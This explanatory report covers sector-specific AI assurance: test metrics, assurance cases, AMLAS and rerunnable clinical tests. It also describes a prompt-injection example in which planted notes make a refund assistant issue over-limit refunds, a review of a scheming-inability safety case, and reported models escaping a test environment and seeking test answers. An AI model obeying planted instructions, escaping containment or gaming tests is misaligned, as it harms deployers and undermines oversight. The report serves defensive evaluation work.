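# Repeatable AI Assurance for Sector-Specific Deployments

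## What AI assurance is and why it depends on the setting

AI assurance is the practice of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy for a stated use. The three verbs come from *Introduction to AI assurance* (UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2024), which traces the word "assurance" to accountancy. Measuring means gathering data on how a system behaves. Evaluating means judging those data against an agreed benchmark and working out the risks. Communicating means giving the findings to the people who must rely on them, through a report, a dashboard or, in future, a certificate.

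Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) distinguish assurance from audit in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They say that auditors look for breaches by examining what a system produces, mostly after its release, while people doing assurance also examine how a team built and runs the system, do so throughout its life, and try to improve it. Others use "audit" more broadly. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, includes processes and management systems among the things one can audit, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for much of what the paper calls assurance.

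### The model and the configured system

An online shop might have an assistant on its website that answers customers' questions and can issue refunds. The assistant is built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text, which the shop rents from a developer. The shop adds written instructions (the prompt), access to order records, a returns policy the assistant can look up, a tool that issues refunds, a limit on each refund, and a staff member who approves anything larger.

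A configured system is a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data sources, safeguards and thresholds as deployed. The term comes from *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed framework for deciding whether to use such systems. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology draws a similar distinction between a model, such as GPT-4, and the system built on it, such as ChatGPT. It adds a further layer for the organisation in which people use the system.

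Srivastava works through a refund assistant of this kind, with invented figures. Someone plants a note in the documents the assistant retrieves, telling it to pay a refund above the limit. In 3 of 20 such trials, the model calls the refund tool for the forbidden amount. It may do so while sending the customer a sensible reply, in which case a tester who scored only the replies would miss it. The shop then installs a check on its own server that rejects over-limit refunds whatever the model outputs. The planted notes trigger tool calls as easily as before, but none of 60 forced attempts ends in a payment. The evidence that over-limit refunds will be blocked comes from testing the server check, which is ordinary software, and no test of the model alone could have supplied it.

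### Why a developer's result may not carry over

A developer tests a model, or a standard product, on cases it chooses itself. The buyer then uses it in a deployment setting, meaning a particular organisation with its own users, data, workflow and rules. *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* (Crick, 2026) observes that the same system can be used with different data, workflows and degrees of human oversight, so a buyer has to interpret any test result with those differences in mind.

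The most obvious difference is the users. The shop's customers may write in slang or in a second language, or complain about products that the developer's tests don't include. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents, meaning systems that take actions through tools, on two sets of tasks. One set simulates airline customer service, including refunds. They reworded each task's instructions five ways without changing the meaning, and how much this hurt performance varied widely between models.

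Data pipelines also differ, as when one shop's order system stores dates or names its fields differently from another's. The same experiments are more reassuring here. Most models still performed well when the researchers changed data formats and tool names, though Rabanser and colleagues caution that they tried only some of the changes that agents meet in practice. Which provider a shop gets the model from can also matter. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governmental members, warns that two providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one compresses it or allows it less text at a time.

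Assurance also depends on the workflow around the system. A clerk who reads every proposed refund before it goes out will catch some of the errors, but nobody will catch them if the assistant pays directly. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest, which might make it a useful helper but an unacceptable autonomous system. An approval step counts as a safeguard only if the clerk reads the requests, and a developer has no way of knowing whether a given shop's clerks do.

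The deployer decides how much error is tolerable. *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the AI Verify Foundation's account of a testing pilot in Singapore, contrasts a healthcare application, where invented facts may be close to intolerable, with an internal helpdesk for employees. The foundation is also concerned about complexity, because each database, process or older system that an organisation connects to a model adds another possible point of failure, and the developer's tests cover none of them.

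There is still a case for putting most of the effort into the developer, because an improvement there benefits every product built on its models. For this reason, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want outside auditors to examine the companies that build the most capable models. They add that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model. But they do not think auditing developers is enough, and also call for assessments of particular sectors and deployments. That seems right, because the shop and the developer cannot inspect each other's work, such as how the developer trained the model or what refund limit the shop set.

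### Reading a test result

How much the setting matters shows up in simple arithmetic. Suppose the shop adds a fraud screen to the assistant. The screen gives every refund request a score from 0 to 1 and flags those that score 0.5 or more for a clerk to examine. Staff later establish which requests were fraudulent. Here are invented counts for 1,000 requests:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
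| Fraudulent | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Genuine | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of fraudulent requests that the screen flags (40 out of 50, or 80%). Specificity is the share of genuine requests that it does not flag (855 out of 950, or 90%). Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct (40 out of 135, or about 30%).

Now move the screen to a shop where only 10 requests in 1,000 are fraudulent, and assume that sensitivity and specificity stay exactly the same. The screen catches 8 frauds and flags 99 honest customers, so its positive predictive value falls to 8 out of 107, or about 7%. Clerks at the first shop examine three or four flagged requests for every fraud they find. At the second they examine thirteen, and they may well stop looking carefully. The screen has not changed at all; the customers have. (Sensitivity and specificity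 can themselves shift between shops, if for example the second attracts cleverer fraudsters.)

These three figures depend on where the shop sets the cut-off, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not. AUROC is the probability that a random positive case, here a fraudulent request, scores higher than a random negative one, here a genuine request. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two fraudulent requests score 0.9 and 0.4, and three genuine ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the fraudulent request scores higher in five of the six pairs of one fraudulent and one genuine request, so the AUROC is 0.83.

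AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a serious fault can leave it unchanged. If every score in that example were halved, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but the top score would be 0.45, and a screen with its cut-off at 0.5 would flag nothing. This is a fault in calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated screen, about three in ten of the requests that score around 0.3 are fraudulent. To measure calibration, testers group cases by score, compare each group's average score with its observed frequency, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

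Both measures also apply to an agent's confidence in its own work. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent, after it finished a task, how confident it was that it had succeeded. Calibration was noticeably better in recent models. AUROC, which here measures how well the agents could tell their successes from their failures, had generally improved on customer-service tasks but not on general-assistant problems. So a shop that wants its assistant to hand doubtful cases to a human needs to check both measures on tasks like its own.

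### Two senses of "repeatable"

An organisation needs its checks to be repeatable in two senses. They should give the same answer when nothing has changed, and people should be able to apply the same checks again when something has changed.

The first sense is harder to achieve with generative AI than it sounds. Language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how random their choice of words is. At zero the choice should in principle be fixed, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that outputs still vary, partly because of how providers' computers batch requests from different customers. Rabanser and colleagues measured how this variation affects agents. They ran every task five times under identical conditions, with the temperature at zero wherever the model allowed it, and scored each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the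 share of runs that succeeded. Five successes score 1, and so do five failures, because both outcomes are predictable. Four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Averaged over tasks, consistency was low for all the models, the newest of which dated from mid-2026, and smaller models often did as well as larger ones or better. The most common rule violation in the customer-service tasks was a wrong charge or refund.

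A check can be repeatable even when the system's behavior varies. If the shop runs each test request many times and reports the rate of correct refunds, that rate can become stable even though single runs differ. A single run is not enough. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the same research group, explains that a single accuracy figure does not distinguish an agent that fails on a fixed set of tasks, which a deployer can identify and route to staff, from one that fails on different tasks each time.

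The second sense is that the check stays usable over time. Six months later, the developer may have replaced the model, the shop may have rewritten its prompt, and a different employee may have to run the same test and compare the results. The employee can do this only if somebody recorded the test cases, the scoring rules, the model version, the provider and the settings. The comparison also depends on repeatability in the first sense. Suppose the assistant handled 92 of 100 test requests correctly on Monday and 88 on Tuesday, though nothing had changed. If it then scores 87 after an update, nobody can tell from that score alone whether the update made it worse.

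Checks may soon need to be repeated. Brundage and colleagues expect that some audit conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, as companies adjust models and the software around them and as users change their habits. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, says that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation are only beginning to emerge.

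### Who does the checking

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) acknowledges that developers, deployers and outside firms can all carry out assurance. The usual names for their roles come from ISO/IEC. In a first-party check, the tester is the organisation that provides the thing being tested. In a second-party check, the tester has a user's interest in it, as a buyer does. In a third-party check, the tester is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. An outside consultant who works on the provider's behalf and under its control is still doing a first-party check.

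The online shop fits two of these descriptions. When it tests the developer's model before signing a contract, it acts as a second party. When it tests the assistant it has built from that model, it acts as a first party, because it provides the configured system. Kim and colleagues use "third-party" more loosely, for anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so readers need to check which meaning a claim of third-party testing uses. Srivastava instead grades independence in four steps: the team itself, a separate team under the same management, an internal function with its own reporting line, and an outside body with no commercial stake in the outcome. Independence makes a tester less likely to bias the result, but it doesn't fix a badly designed test.

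### The assurance cycle

Repeatable assurance runs in a cycle of six steps: describe the setting, state claims, test, decide, monitor, rerun.

To describe the setting, the shop writes down who uses the assistant, which records it reads, how much it may refund on its own and who approves larger refunds. A claim is a testable statement about how the configured system behaves in that setting, for example that no refund above the limit goes out without a clerk's approval. If a claim concerns a rate, such as the share of refunds that are correct, the shop sets an acceptance threshold, which is the value the result must reach for the claim to stand. It sets the threshold before the test because people who have already seen a score find it easy to believe it is good enough. The shop then tests the assistant on cases from its own business.

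In Srivastava's framework, a system that passes its tests still needs authorisation from a named person, who grants it for a limited period and on stated conditions. That person can also restrict the system, send it back for repair or stop it. Once the assistant is live, staff monitor it for signs that the evidence no longer holds, such as a run of complaints about wrong refunds. Such a sign, or a planned change such as a new model version, leads to a rerun of some or all of the checks.

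Srivastava adds a step to the cycle called challenge, in which independent people retest the safeguards and check whether the monitoring would detect a failure. Brundage and colleagues suggest deep reviews at intervals for things that change slowly, such as governance, reviews prompted by major events, and automatic monitoring for whatever changes fastest. These are proposals, and Srivastava says that nobody has yet shown the framework to improve decisions and lists the cost of keeping its records at scale among the unknowns.

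The starting point of a rerun depends on what has changed. If the shop only receives a new version of the same model, the old claims probably still fit and staff can go straight to the stored cases. If the shop lets the assistant change delivery addresses as well as pay refunds, staff have to start again from the description of the setting, because the old cases may all pass without testing address changes.

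## From a description of the setting to claims that can be tested

Before a hospital tests an AI tool it has bought, it has to decide what to test. It does this in six steps: describe how people will use the tool and within what limits, identify the hazards, rank them by consequence, write testable claims, set an acceptance threshold for each claim, and name the evidence each claim needs. A team that starts with the tests it already has may measure how well the tool writes without checking for errors that could injure a patient.

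In this invented example, a hospital uses a language model to draft discharge summaries, the documents from which a patient's family doctor learns what happened in hospital and what should follow. The model drafts each summary from the patient's record, and a ward doctor corrects and signs it. All the figures for this hospital are illustrative.

### Describing the use and its limits

The intended use is drafting summaries for adults leaving the medical wards. The users are the ward doctors who sign the summaries and the family doctors who rely on them. The limits exclude children, maternity patients and anyone whose notes are partly on paper, and the tool cannot send a summary itself.

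A useful description also covers where information is stored, including details nobody would learn from the supplier. At this hospital, for example, most drug allergies are in a dedicated field of the electronic record, but some appear only in a nurse's typed note or a scanned letter from another hospital.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), which sets out the University of York's method for assuring machine learning, includes several hospital examples of how much such details matter. The safety requirements for a cancer-screening tool depend on the clinical pathway around it, including how closely an independent clinician scrutinises its output. The tool's performance may also vary with the type of X-ray machine. Models that predict deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care are highly sensitive to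 each hospital's criteria for admitting patients to the unit, which change with demand and capacity.

### Finding hazards and ranking them

A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm. To find hazards, the hospital can ask doctors, pharmacists and family doctors what might go wrong at each point between the record and the patient. It can also look at experience with similar tools. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' charts. The comments were mostly positive, but where the physicians found inaccuracies, they reported missing or confusing information more often than invented facts. Missing facts are harder to notice than false ones, so omissions may be more common than the physicians reported.

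*Automated generation of discharge summaries* found an average of 2.84 mistakes per summary in 25 German summaries written by a language model, and a third of the summaries gave the wrong age. Neither study is large enough to estimate the error rate of the hospital's own tool, but they suggest that a tester who checks only for invented facts would miss many of the mistakes.

So the hospital lists an omitted drug allergy as a hazard and writes down how the omission could reach a patient. For example, a penicillin allergy appears only in a scanned letter. The tool misses it, the ward doctor signs the draft at the end of a long shift, the family doctor prescribes penicillin, and the patient has a severe reaction. Hawkins and colleagues want a chain like this for every hazard because it connects a fault in the model to an injury and shows where someone could intervene.

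Srivastava keeps failure and harm apart for the same reason. A doctor may catch a failure before it hurts anyone, and harm can also occur when nothing has failed, as when an accurate summary reveals a confidential diagnosis to a relative who opens the letter. For harms that have no sensible price, such as an allergic reaction, Srivastava multiplies three probabilities:

P(failure) × P(harm, given the failure) × P(harm of at least a stated severity, given harm)

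Safeguards act mainly on the middle term. Each term needs its own evidence, and a test of the model's drafts supplies only the first.

Srivastava proposes ranking hazards with a register that records the severity, reach, duration and reversibility of their consequences. The team rates each consequence as though no safeguards existed, and rates it high if it is severe or irreversible. An omitted allergy therefore goes near the top of the hospital's list even though a doctor reads every draft, while clumsy wording stays near the bottom however often it occurs. Ignoring safeguards at this stage seems wise, because a team that has already marked the allergy hazard as minor on the assumption that doctors check the drafts has little reason to find out whether they do.

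### Writing claims and fixing thresholds

"The tool is safe" is not a testable claim, because no particular result would refute it. Even "the tool does not omit important information" leaves a tester to decide what is important. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* has a usable definition: an omission is the absence of clinically salient information that was in the reference text and was necessary for safe and effective care. For allergies the hospital can be more specific still. It writes three claims:

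| Claim | Acceptance threshold (illustrative) | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every allergy in the dedicated field appears in the draft | No omissions in any test | Repeated attempts to produce a draft without the allergy |
| The draft includes allergies that appear only in notes or letters | At most 2% omitted | Past cases from this hospital, with two pharmacists agreeing the correct allergies |
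| Ward doctors correct drafts that omit an allergy | At least 50% corrected | A trial in which doctors review drafts with planted omissions |

The threshold for the dedicated field can be strict because the hospital has ordinary software copy the field into every draft, whatever the model writes. (The German researchers similarly proposed preventing wrong ages by calculating the age before the model receives the data.) Ordinary software can't do the same for a scanned letter, so the hospital has to choose a tolerable error rate.

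Hawkins and colleagues list three sources for such a figure: the performance of an existing system, existing safety standards, and the views of experts and users who know the setting. Suppose an audit shows that when doctors write summaries unaided, they leave out 1% of the allergies that appear only in notes or letters. This rate should be compared with the rate in signed summaries made with the tool, since drafts aren't sent out. Among 1,000 patients with such an allergy, a tool that omits 2% produces 20 faulty drafts. If doctors correct half of them, 10 faulty summaries go out, as many as before. If doctors correct only 30%, 14 go out and the tool has made care worse, even though its error rate is still within the 2% limit. So neither the 2% limit nor the 50% correction rate is enough without the other.

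Matching the old process is not always good enough, because the old process may have been poor. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and found that "no worse than" claims often relied on a baseline without establishing whether anyone had assured it. Many also lacked a numerical threshold. A hospital that finds its doctors omit 1% of these allergies might reasonably aim for a lower rate.

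A tool could meet the threshold for omitted allergies by listing every drug in the record as a possible allergy, but doctors would soon ignore the list. The hospital therefore also needs a claim about false allergies. Errors of the same kind can also differ in seriousness. Hawkins and colleagues point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than misreading it as 30. Similarly, the hospital might set a tighter limit for allergies that have caused a life-threatening reaction than for those that caused a mild rash. The tighter limit would require more test cases, because rarer errors take longer to find.

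### Putting the claims into an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. When the claim is about safety, people usually call it a safety case. For the allergy hazard it might look like this:

- Claim: signed summaries omit drug allergies no more often than they did before the hospital introduced the tool.
- Context: adults leaving the medical wards, the current version of the tool, and a ward doctor who reviews each draft.
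- Argument: an allergy goes missing only if the draft omits it and the doctor fails to restore it, so the main claim holds if the three claims in the table hold.
- Evidence: the test results for each of those three claims, and the audit of summaries that doctors wrote unaided.

The argument is the easiest part for teams to leave out, because good test results look convincing without it. Writing it down exposes the hospital's assumptions, so the hospital can investigate each one. Here, the hospital assumes that doctors in a trial behave like doctors on a busy ward, that planted omissions are about as easy to spot as real ones, and that last year's records resemble next year's.

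Large cases have many layers of claims, and engineers often draw them as diagrams. Hawkins and colleagues use Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols for such diagrams, while Lee and colleagues use a scheme called claims, arguments, evidence. A hospital could use either or neither, as long as a reader can trace each claim to its evidence.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS is a method for building a safety case while developers are still building the machine-learning component. At the end of each of its six stages, the team fills in a ready-made argument pattern. If any stage gives a bad result, the team may have to return to an earlier one.

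Stage 1, scoping, starts from a hazard analysis of the whole system. The team decides which safety requirements the machine-learning component must meet and writes them without naming any technology or metric. In a self-driving car, for example, the component might have to identify pedestrians on or near a crossing when the car is 50 metres away. If a person or another component can catch its errors, the requirement may be less strict, but the team must allow for automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily.

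In stage 2 the team turns these requirements into measurable ones. The pedestrian requirement now includes detecting people with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and locating them to within 5 pixels. Hawkins and colleagues insist on requirements for robustness as well as performance, so the component must also cope with different lighting and with people in unusual poses. The team then checks that the requirements still serve the original purpose, either by having experts review them or by simulating a system that meets them. The hospital similarly turned "don't omit allergies" into a limit of 2%.

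Stage 3 requires data to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues mention a model for detecting acute kidney failure for which 93.6% of the training data came from men. Full coverage is rarely possible. For a system that reads road signs, 43 kinds of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction make 16,856 combinations, so the team has to state which are missing and why that is tolerable. Accuracy depends partly on how people decide the correct answers. In one study of retinal disease, the same model's errors fell by 30% when three specialists adjudicated the answers instead of taking a majority vote. The hospital's two pharmacists therefore have good reason to discuss the cases on which they disagree.

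Developers train the model in stage 4. They log their main decisions and use an internal test set to choose between candidate models. In stage 5, verification, people sufficiently independent of the developers try to make the chosen model fail, using data the developers have never seen. Every safety requirement needs at least one verification activity, which can be a test or a mathematical proof. Proofs can be hard to interpret, even though they sound stronger than tests. For instance, proving that a tiny change to an image's pixels will not alter the result gives little information about how the model copes with rain.

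In stage 6, the team connects the model to the rest of the system and tests it in realistic scenarios. One example is a six-month hospital trial of an eye-disease tool whose suggestions clinicians can override. The team also predicts the errors the model will still make, designs the system to tolerate them, and arranges to monitor whether its assumptions hold. The team repeats this stage for every update.

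AMLAS only partly suits the discharge tool. It focuses mainly on models that developers train in advance on labelled examples, and a hospital that rents a language model cannot set requirements for the training data or choose between candidate models. The hospital therefore cannot carry out most of stage 4 or much of stage 3, though the rules about test data still apply. The other stages transfer well. Hawkins and colleagues published this first version before they had validated the method in case studies, so its authority rests mainly on established safety engineering.

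### Claim types and patterns for generative AI

Lee and colleagues wrote with generative systems in mind. They distinguish claims by what makes the system safe:

- An assertion-based claim is that the system is safe outright, or at least as safe as something else. "No more omissions than before" is of this type.
- A constrained claim holds only within stated limits, such as adults on medical wards.
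- A capability-limited claim is that the system cannot do the harmful thing. The discharge tool cannot send a summary, for example.

A capability limit may come from the design around the model or from the model's own behavior, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests. An engineer can check a design limit by inspecting the tool's permissions and trying to bypass them, but a model's refusals need much broader testing because a new wording may defeat them. Lee and colleagues count a refusal by a filter outside the model as a design control.

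They also offer four reusable patterns, each combining claims, arguments and evidence for a recurring problem. The discovery-driven pattern is for hazards that emerge only during testing. The team restricts the system's use, explains and fixes each new hazard, then measures how often it still occurs. The continuous-evolution pattern covers updates, where each new version must match the previous one. The threshold-comparator pattern applies when several limits exist and may conflict, so the team has to justify in advance how it will combine or prioritise them. The marginal-risk pattern is for tasks without an agreed right answer, where the team compares the new process with the old. The hospital doesn't need this last pattern for allergies, which a patient either has or lacks, but might use it to judge whether summaries are clear.

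Lee and colleagues apply the marginal-risk pattern to a government system for scoring suppliers' bids. Two people used to score each bid, and in the pilot OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of them. On 200 synthetic bids, pairs of human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and human-AI pairs were inconsistent 2.8% of the time. The limit was 5%, and they conclude that the government can safely adopt the system.

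That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. A gap of 0.2 percentage points across 200 bids is less than one bid, and two reviewers who agree may both be wrong. The 5% limit is also looser than the human baseline, so an AI reviewer at 4.9% would have met it while making the process less consistent. This shows that using a good template does not guarantee a good threshold, a problem similar to the weakness that Lee and colleagues found in the literature.

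### What another hospital can reuse

If a second hospital buys the same discharge tool, it can start from the first hospital's list of hazards and reuse the wording of the claims, the definition of an omission, the scoring rules and the layout of the case. It has to write its own description of the setting, audit its existing summaries, set its own thresholds, and collect its own test cases and results.

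When a team reuses a module of a safety case, it sometimes has to change the argument as well as the specific claims and evidence, which are all that Lee and colleagues suggest replacing. If the second hospital keeps all its allergies in typed notes, software has no dedicated field to copy, and the safeguard behind the strictest claim is gone. If its doctors sign summaries in batches at the end of the week, the assumption that they correct half the omissions may be badly wrong. A team that kept the first hospital's argument and only changed the numbers could miss both problems.

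In England the health service divides this work between two standards. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that DCB0160 covers organisations that deploy and use health IT systems, while DCB0129 covers manufacturers. According to the NHS, a hospital has the right to request the manufacturer's clinical safety case report. The report identifies risks, the controls within the product, and any controls left to the hospital. The hospital must put the controls left to it in place and carry out its own assessment. For example, a manufacturer might state that a doctor must check each draft against the allergy record, but only the hospital can establish whether doctors have time to do so.

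Suppliers' documents must also be good enough for hospitals to make an informed assessment. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires a hazard log that records how each hazard is detected, evaluated, mitigated and monitored, with dates or version numbers so that readers can track changes. This log is probably the most useful document a supplier can pass on to a hospital with a new version of the tool, because it shows which hazards the supplier has reconsidered.

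### Confirmation bias and paperwork

The main objection to assurance cases is that the people who write them start from the conclusion. They usually want the system approved, so they look for evidence that supports the claim and stop when they have enough. Templates may make this worse, since filling in a ready-made argument can feel like making one, and the result may be a long document that nobody consults again.

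A review of a safety case from Google DeepMind gives the objection some force. The case was an argument that one of the company's models was unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims of its own. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, praised it as unusually explicit, but found that it lacked much of what they would expect in other safety-critical industries. Their general criteria apply equally well to a hospital. A sound case should make clear:

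- which decision it supports, and exactly which harms it covers;
- where the system begins and ends, including its tools and safeguards;
- who will use it, for what, and under what oversight;
- which hazards the team found, how much risk is tolerable, and how much remains;
- why results on the chosen tests should predict behavior in real use;
- how long the case remains valid, and which changes would end it sooner.

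The reviewers found gaps under every one of these headings. The developer had also listed some doubts about its own argument without explaining why the remaining risk was acceptable. These findings call for some caution because the reviewers had little contact with the company and could not tell whether the case had supported a real deployment decision or was a research exercise. Some of the missing material may exist unpublished. The reviewers also judged the case by a method that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had helped devise.

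The usual reply to the objection is to bring in people who want to prove the case wrong. Barrett and colleagues first read the case separately, to avoid groupthink, and then assumed that the system was not safe to deploy. They attached each doubt to the step in the argument it threatened. They also wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments for the opposite conclusion. A counter-case for the discharge tool might be that doctors will correct fewer omissions as they come to trust the drafts. The hospital can test this by planting omissions again six months later.

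Authors can build some of this in from the start by writing down what evidence would overturn each claim and then looking for it. For the allergy claims, that means searching for records in places the tool does not read.

This outside review took six people about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months, which few hospitals could spare for a drafting tool. But when the team pooled its notes from the first read-through, it had already spotted many of the eventual findings, and the more experienced members had spotted more than the others. A few experienced outsiders might therefore catch a good share of the problems in a day or two each, though nobody has tested this for hospital tools.

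Challenging a safety case does less to stop it from becoming a paperwork exercise. Barrett and colleagues accept that having a safety case does not ensure that decision-makers understand the risks, and they want reviewers to look for signs that the organisation uses it to learn. One sign is whether the work changed the system, and a team that can't point to such a change has probably just been filling in a form. At the invented hospital, for example, the hazard analysis led staff to have software copy the allergy field into every draft.

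## Building tests that can be run again

The hospital allows drafts from its discharge tool to omit at most 2% of the drug allergies that appear only in notes or letters. A pharmacist could check this once by reading a few hundred drafts and counting the omissions. But suppose the supplier updates the model after the pharmacist has left, and a colleague repeats the check with different patients and a stricter definition of an omission. If the result differs, nobody can tell whether the difference comes from the model or the test. According to the AI Verify Foundation, participants in Singapore's testing pilot wanted standards that would lead two testers of the same system to the same outcome.

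### The parts of a rerunnable test

A test that other people can rerun has six parts. For the allergy claim they might look like this:

| Part | What the hospital keeps |
|---|---|
| Versioned cases | Past patient records, each with the allergies that two pharmacists agreed on, labelled version 1.0.0 |
| Frozen protocol | Instructions for loading the records, the number of drafts per record, and what to do when a run fails |
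| Recorded configuration | Model version, provider, prompt, search settings, surrounding software and date |
| Scoring rule | The draft must name the drug and say that the patient is allergic to it; "see previous letter" counts as an omission |
| Stored raw outputs | Every draft in full, the documents the tool retrieved, and each score |
| Named owner | The chief pharmacist, who approves changes to the test and answers for its upkeep |

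The protocol is the procedure for running the test, and it stays the same between runs. The configuration describes the system under test, which may well have changed, so the hospital records the configuration instead of keeping it fixed. The tool's prompt is part of the configuration because, if the supplier rewrites it to suit a new model, the hospital wants to know how the new combination performs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science likewise advises testers to keep scoring identical in every comparison, but to decide based on the test's purpose whether to keep prompts and settings fixed too.

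The test itself sometimes has to change. The network suggests a three-part version number, in which the first part changes with a major redesign, the second with additions and the third with bug fixes. After a redesign, the hospital should run its current tool on both the old and new tests. Otherwise it can't compare this year's score with last year's.

Storing outputs lets the hospital correct its own scoring mistakes. If the pharmacists discover that their rule wrongly counted "penicillin: rash" as an omission, they can rescore last year's drafts even if the supplier has since withdrawn the model that wrote them. The network also wants testers to label each run as debugging, development or final, which makes it harder to report a lucky trial run as the result.

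There is little evidence on how much these records help in practice. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of ways to build these records into software, including systems that automatically block an update if the required evidence is missing. Many of the studies proposed designs or prototypes, and fewer tested them in realistic use. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of AI in healthcare, found repeated calls for clear ownership but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

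### Where the cases come from

The hospital's own records are the obvious source of test cases, because they contain its real patients and show how its staff file information. The hospital has to rebuild each record as it stood at the moment of discharge, because the current version may include letters that arrived after the patient went home, or the signed discharge summary itself, with the allergies already listed.

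Choosing which patients to test on can introduce a similar error. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside a medical records system, warns against excluding patients from test groups based on facts known only after the prediction. Old records also reflect the medical practice of their time, and Lee, In and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, point to two studies in which models performed substantially worse on later patients.

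A silent trial avoids these problems by running the tool on live data, but it covers only the patients who come in during the trial, so rare allergies may not turn up. Experts can write scenarios for these allergies, but only the ones they think of, and their invented notes are likely to be tidier than real ones.

Language models can generate many more test cases from the ones experts write. *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a test of customer-service chatbots in Southeast Asia. The company that built them supplied 68 questions on sensitive subjects such as race and religion, and the testers used language models to turn these into 680 hostile prompts. This is an easy way to vary the wording, but the variants will probably miss any subject that the original questions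 miss.

Past incidents make good test cases because they show failures that happened in use. However, they include only the failures somebody noticed, and the supplier may already have fixed them. They are better for checking that an old fault has not returned than for estimating how often the tool fails.

Testers of a conversational system, such as the online shop's refund assistant, can have a second language model play the customer. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) tests agents this way, with a list of subgoals for the agent to achieve in each conversation. Simulated customers can hold thousands of conversations overnight, but they may be more patient and articulate than real customers.

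The hospital should report results for each source separately. Only a representative sample of real patients can show whether the tool omits more than 2% of allergies. If the pharmacists add 50 especially difficult scenarios to that sample, the combined figure no longer estimates the omission rate for any defined group of patients.

### Holding cases back

A system adjusted until it passes a test may be good only at that test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore recommends three separate sets of cases. Testers explore the system's behavior with a handful, adjust prompts and settings on 70–80% of the cases, and keep the remaining 20–30% unseen until they finish adjusting. These proportions are rules of thumb, and a hospital that buys a finished tool and changes little can keep far more cases unseen.

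Cases can also leak to the supplier. The hospital might send it failed cases so that it can fix the errors, or the supplier might keep the records that pass through its servers during testing. The supplier could then train on those cases, deliberately or not, and the next version would do better on them than on new patients. The hospital can reduce this risk by reporting failures from the development cases only, and by specifying in the contract what the supplier may keep.

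NIST has launched a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported. The launch followed reports that OpenAI models had escaped their testing environment and compromised the Hugging Face platform. A capable agent may look for the answers itself, for instance by searching online or opening a solution file left in the test environment, so the answers need to be kept where it cannot reach them.

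A test set can become less useful even if it hasn't leaked. The hospital may adopt a new form for outside letters or begin treating patients with different conditions, and a correct answer may become wrong when guidance changes. Scores may also reach 100%, after which the test can no longer show improvement. The owner then has to retire some cases, add recent ones and give the set a new version number.

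### A silent trial from data feed to decision

For a model that predicts an outcome, a silent trial is usually the last test before anyone acts on the predictions. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, call the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety a major gap, which such trials could help fill. But *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for running them, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports huge variation in methods and measures. For now, hospitals have to piece together a procedure from published examples.

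*Accelerating health system innovation* describes how the work at Duke University's health system starts before the trial. Clinical experts help to define the outcome, and the team sets targets relative to current practice. The team then tests the model on past patients and, where possible, on more recent ones and on patients from its community hospitals. It measures the model's accuracy, the number of alerts per shift and the time each alert takes to evaluate. A model that passes these tests moves on to silent mode.

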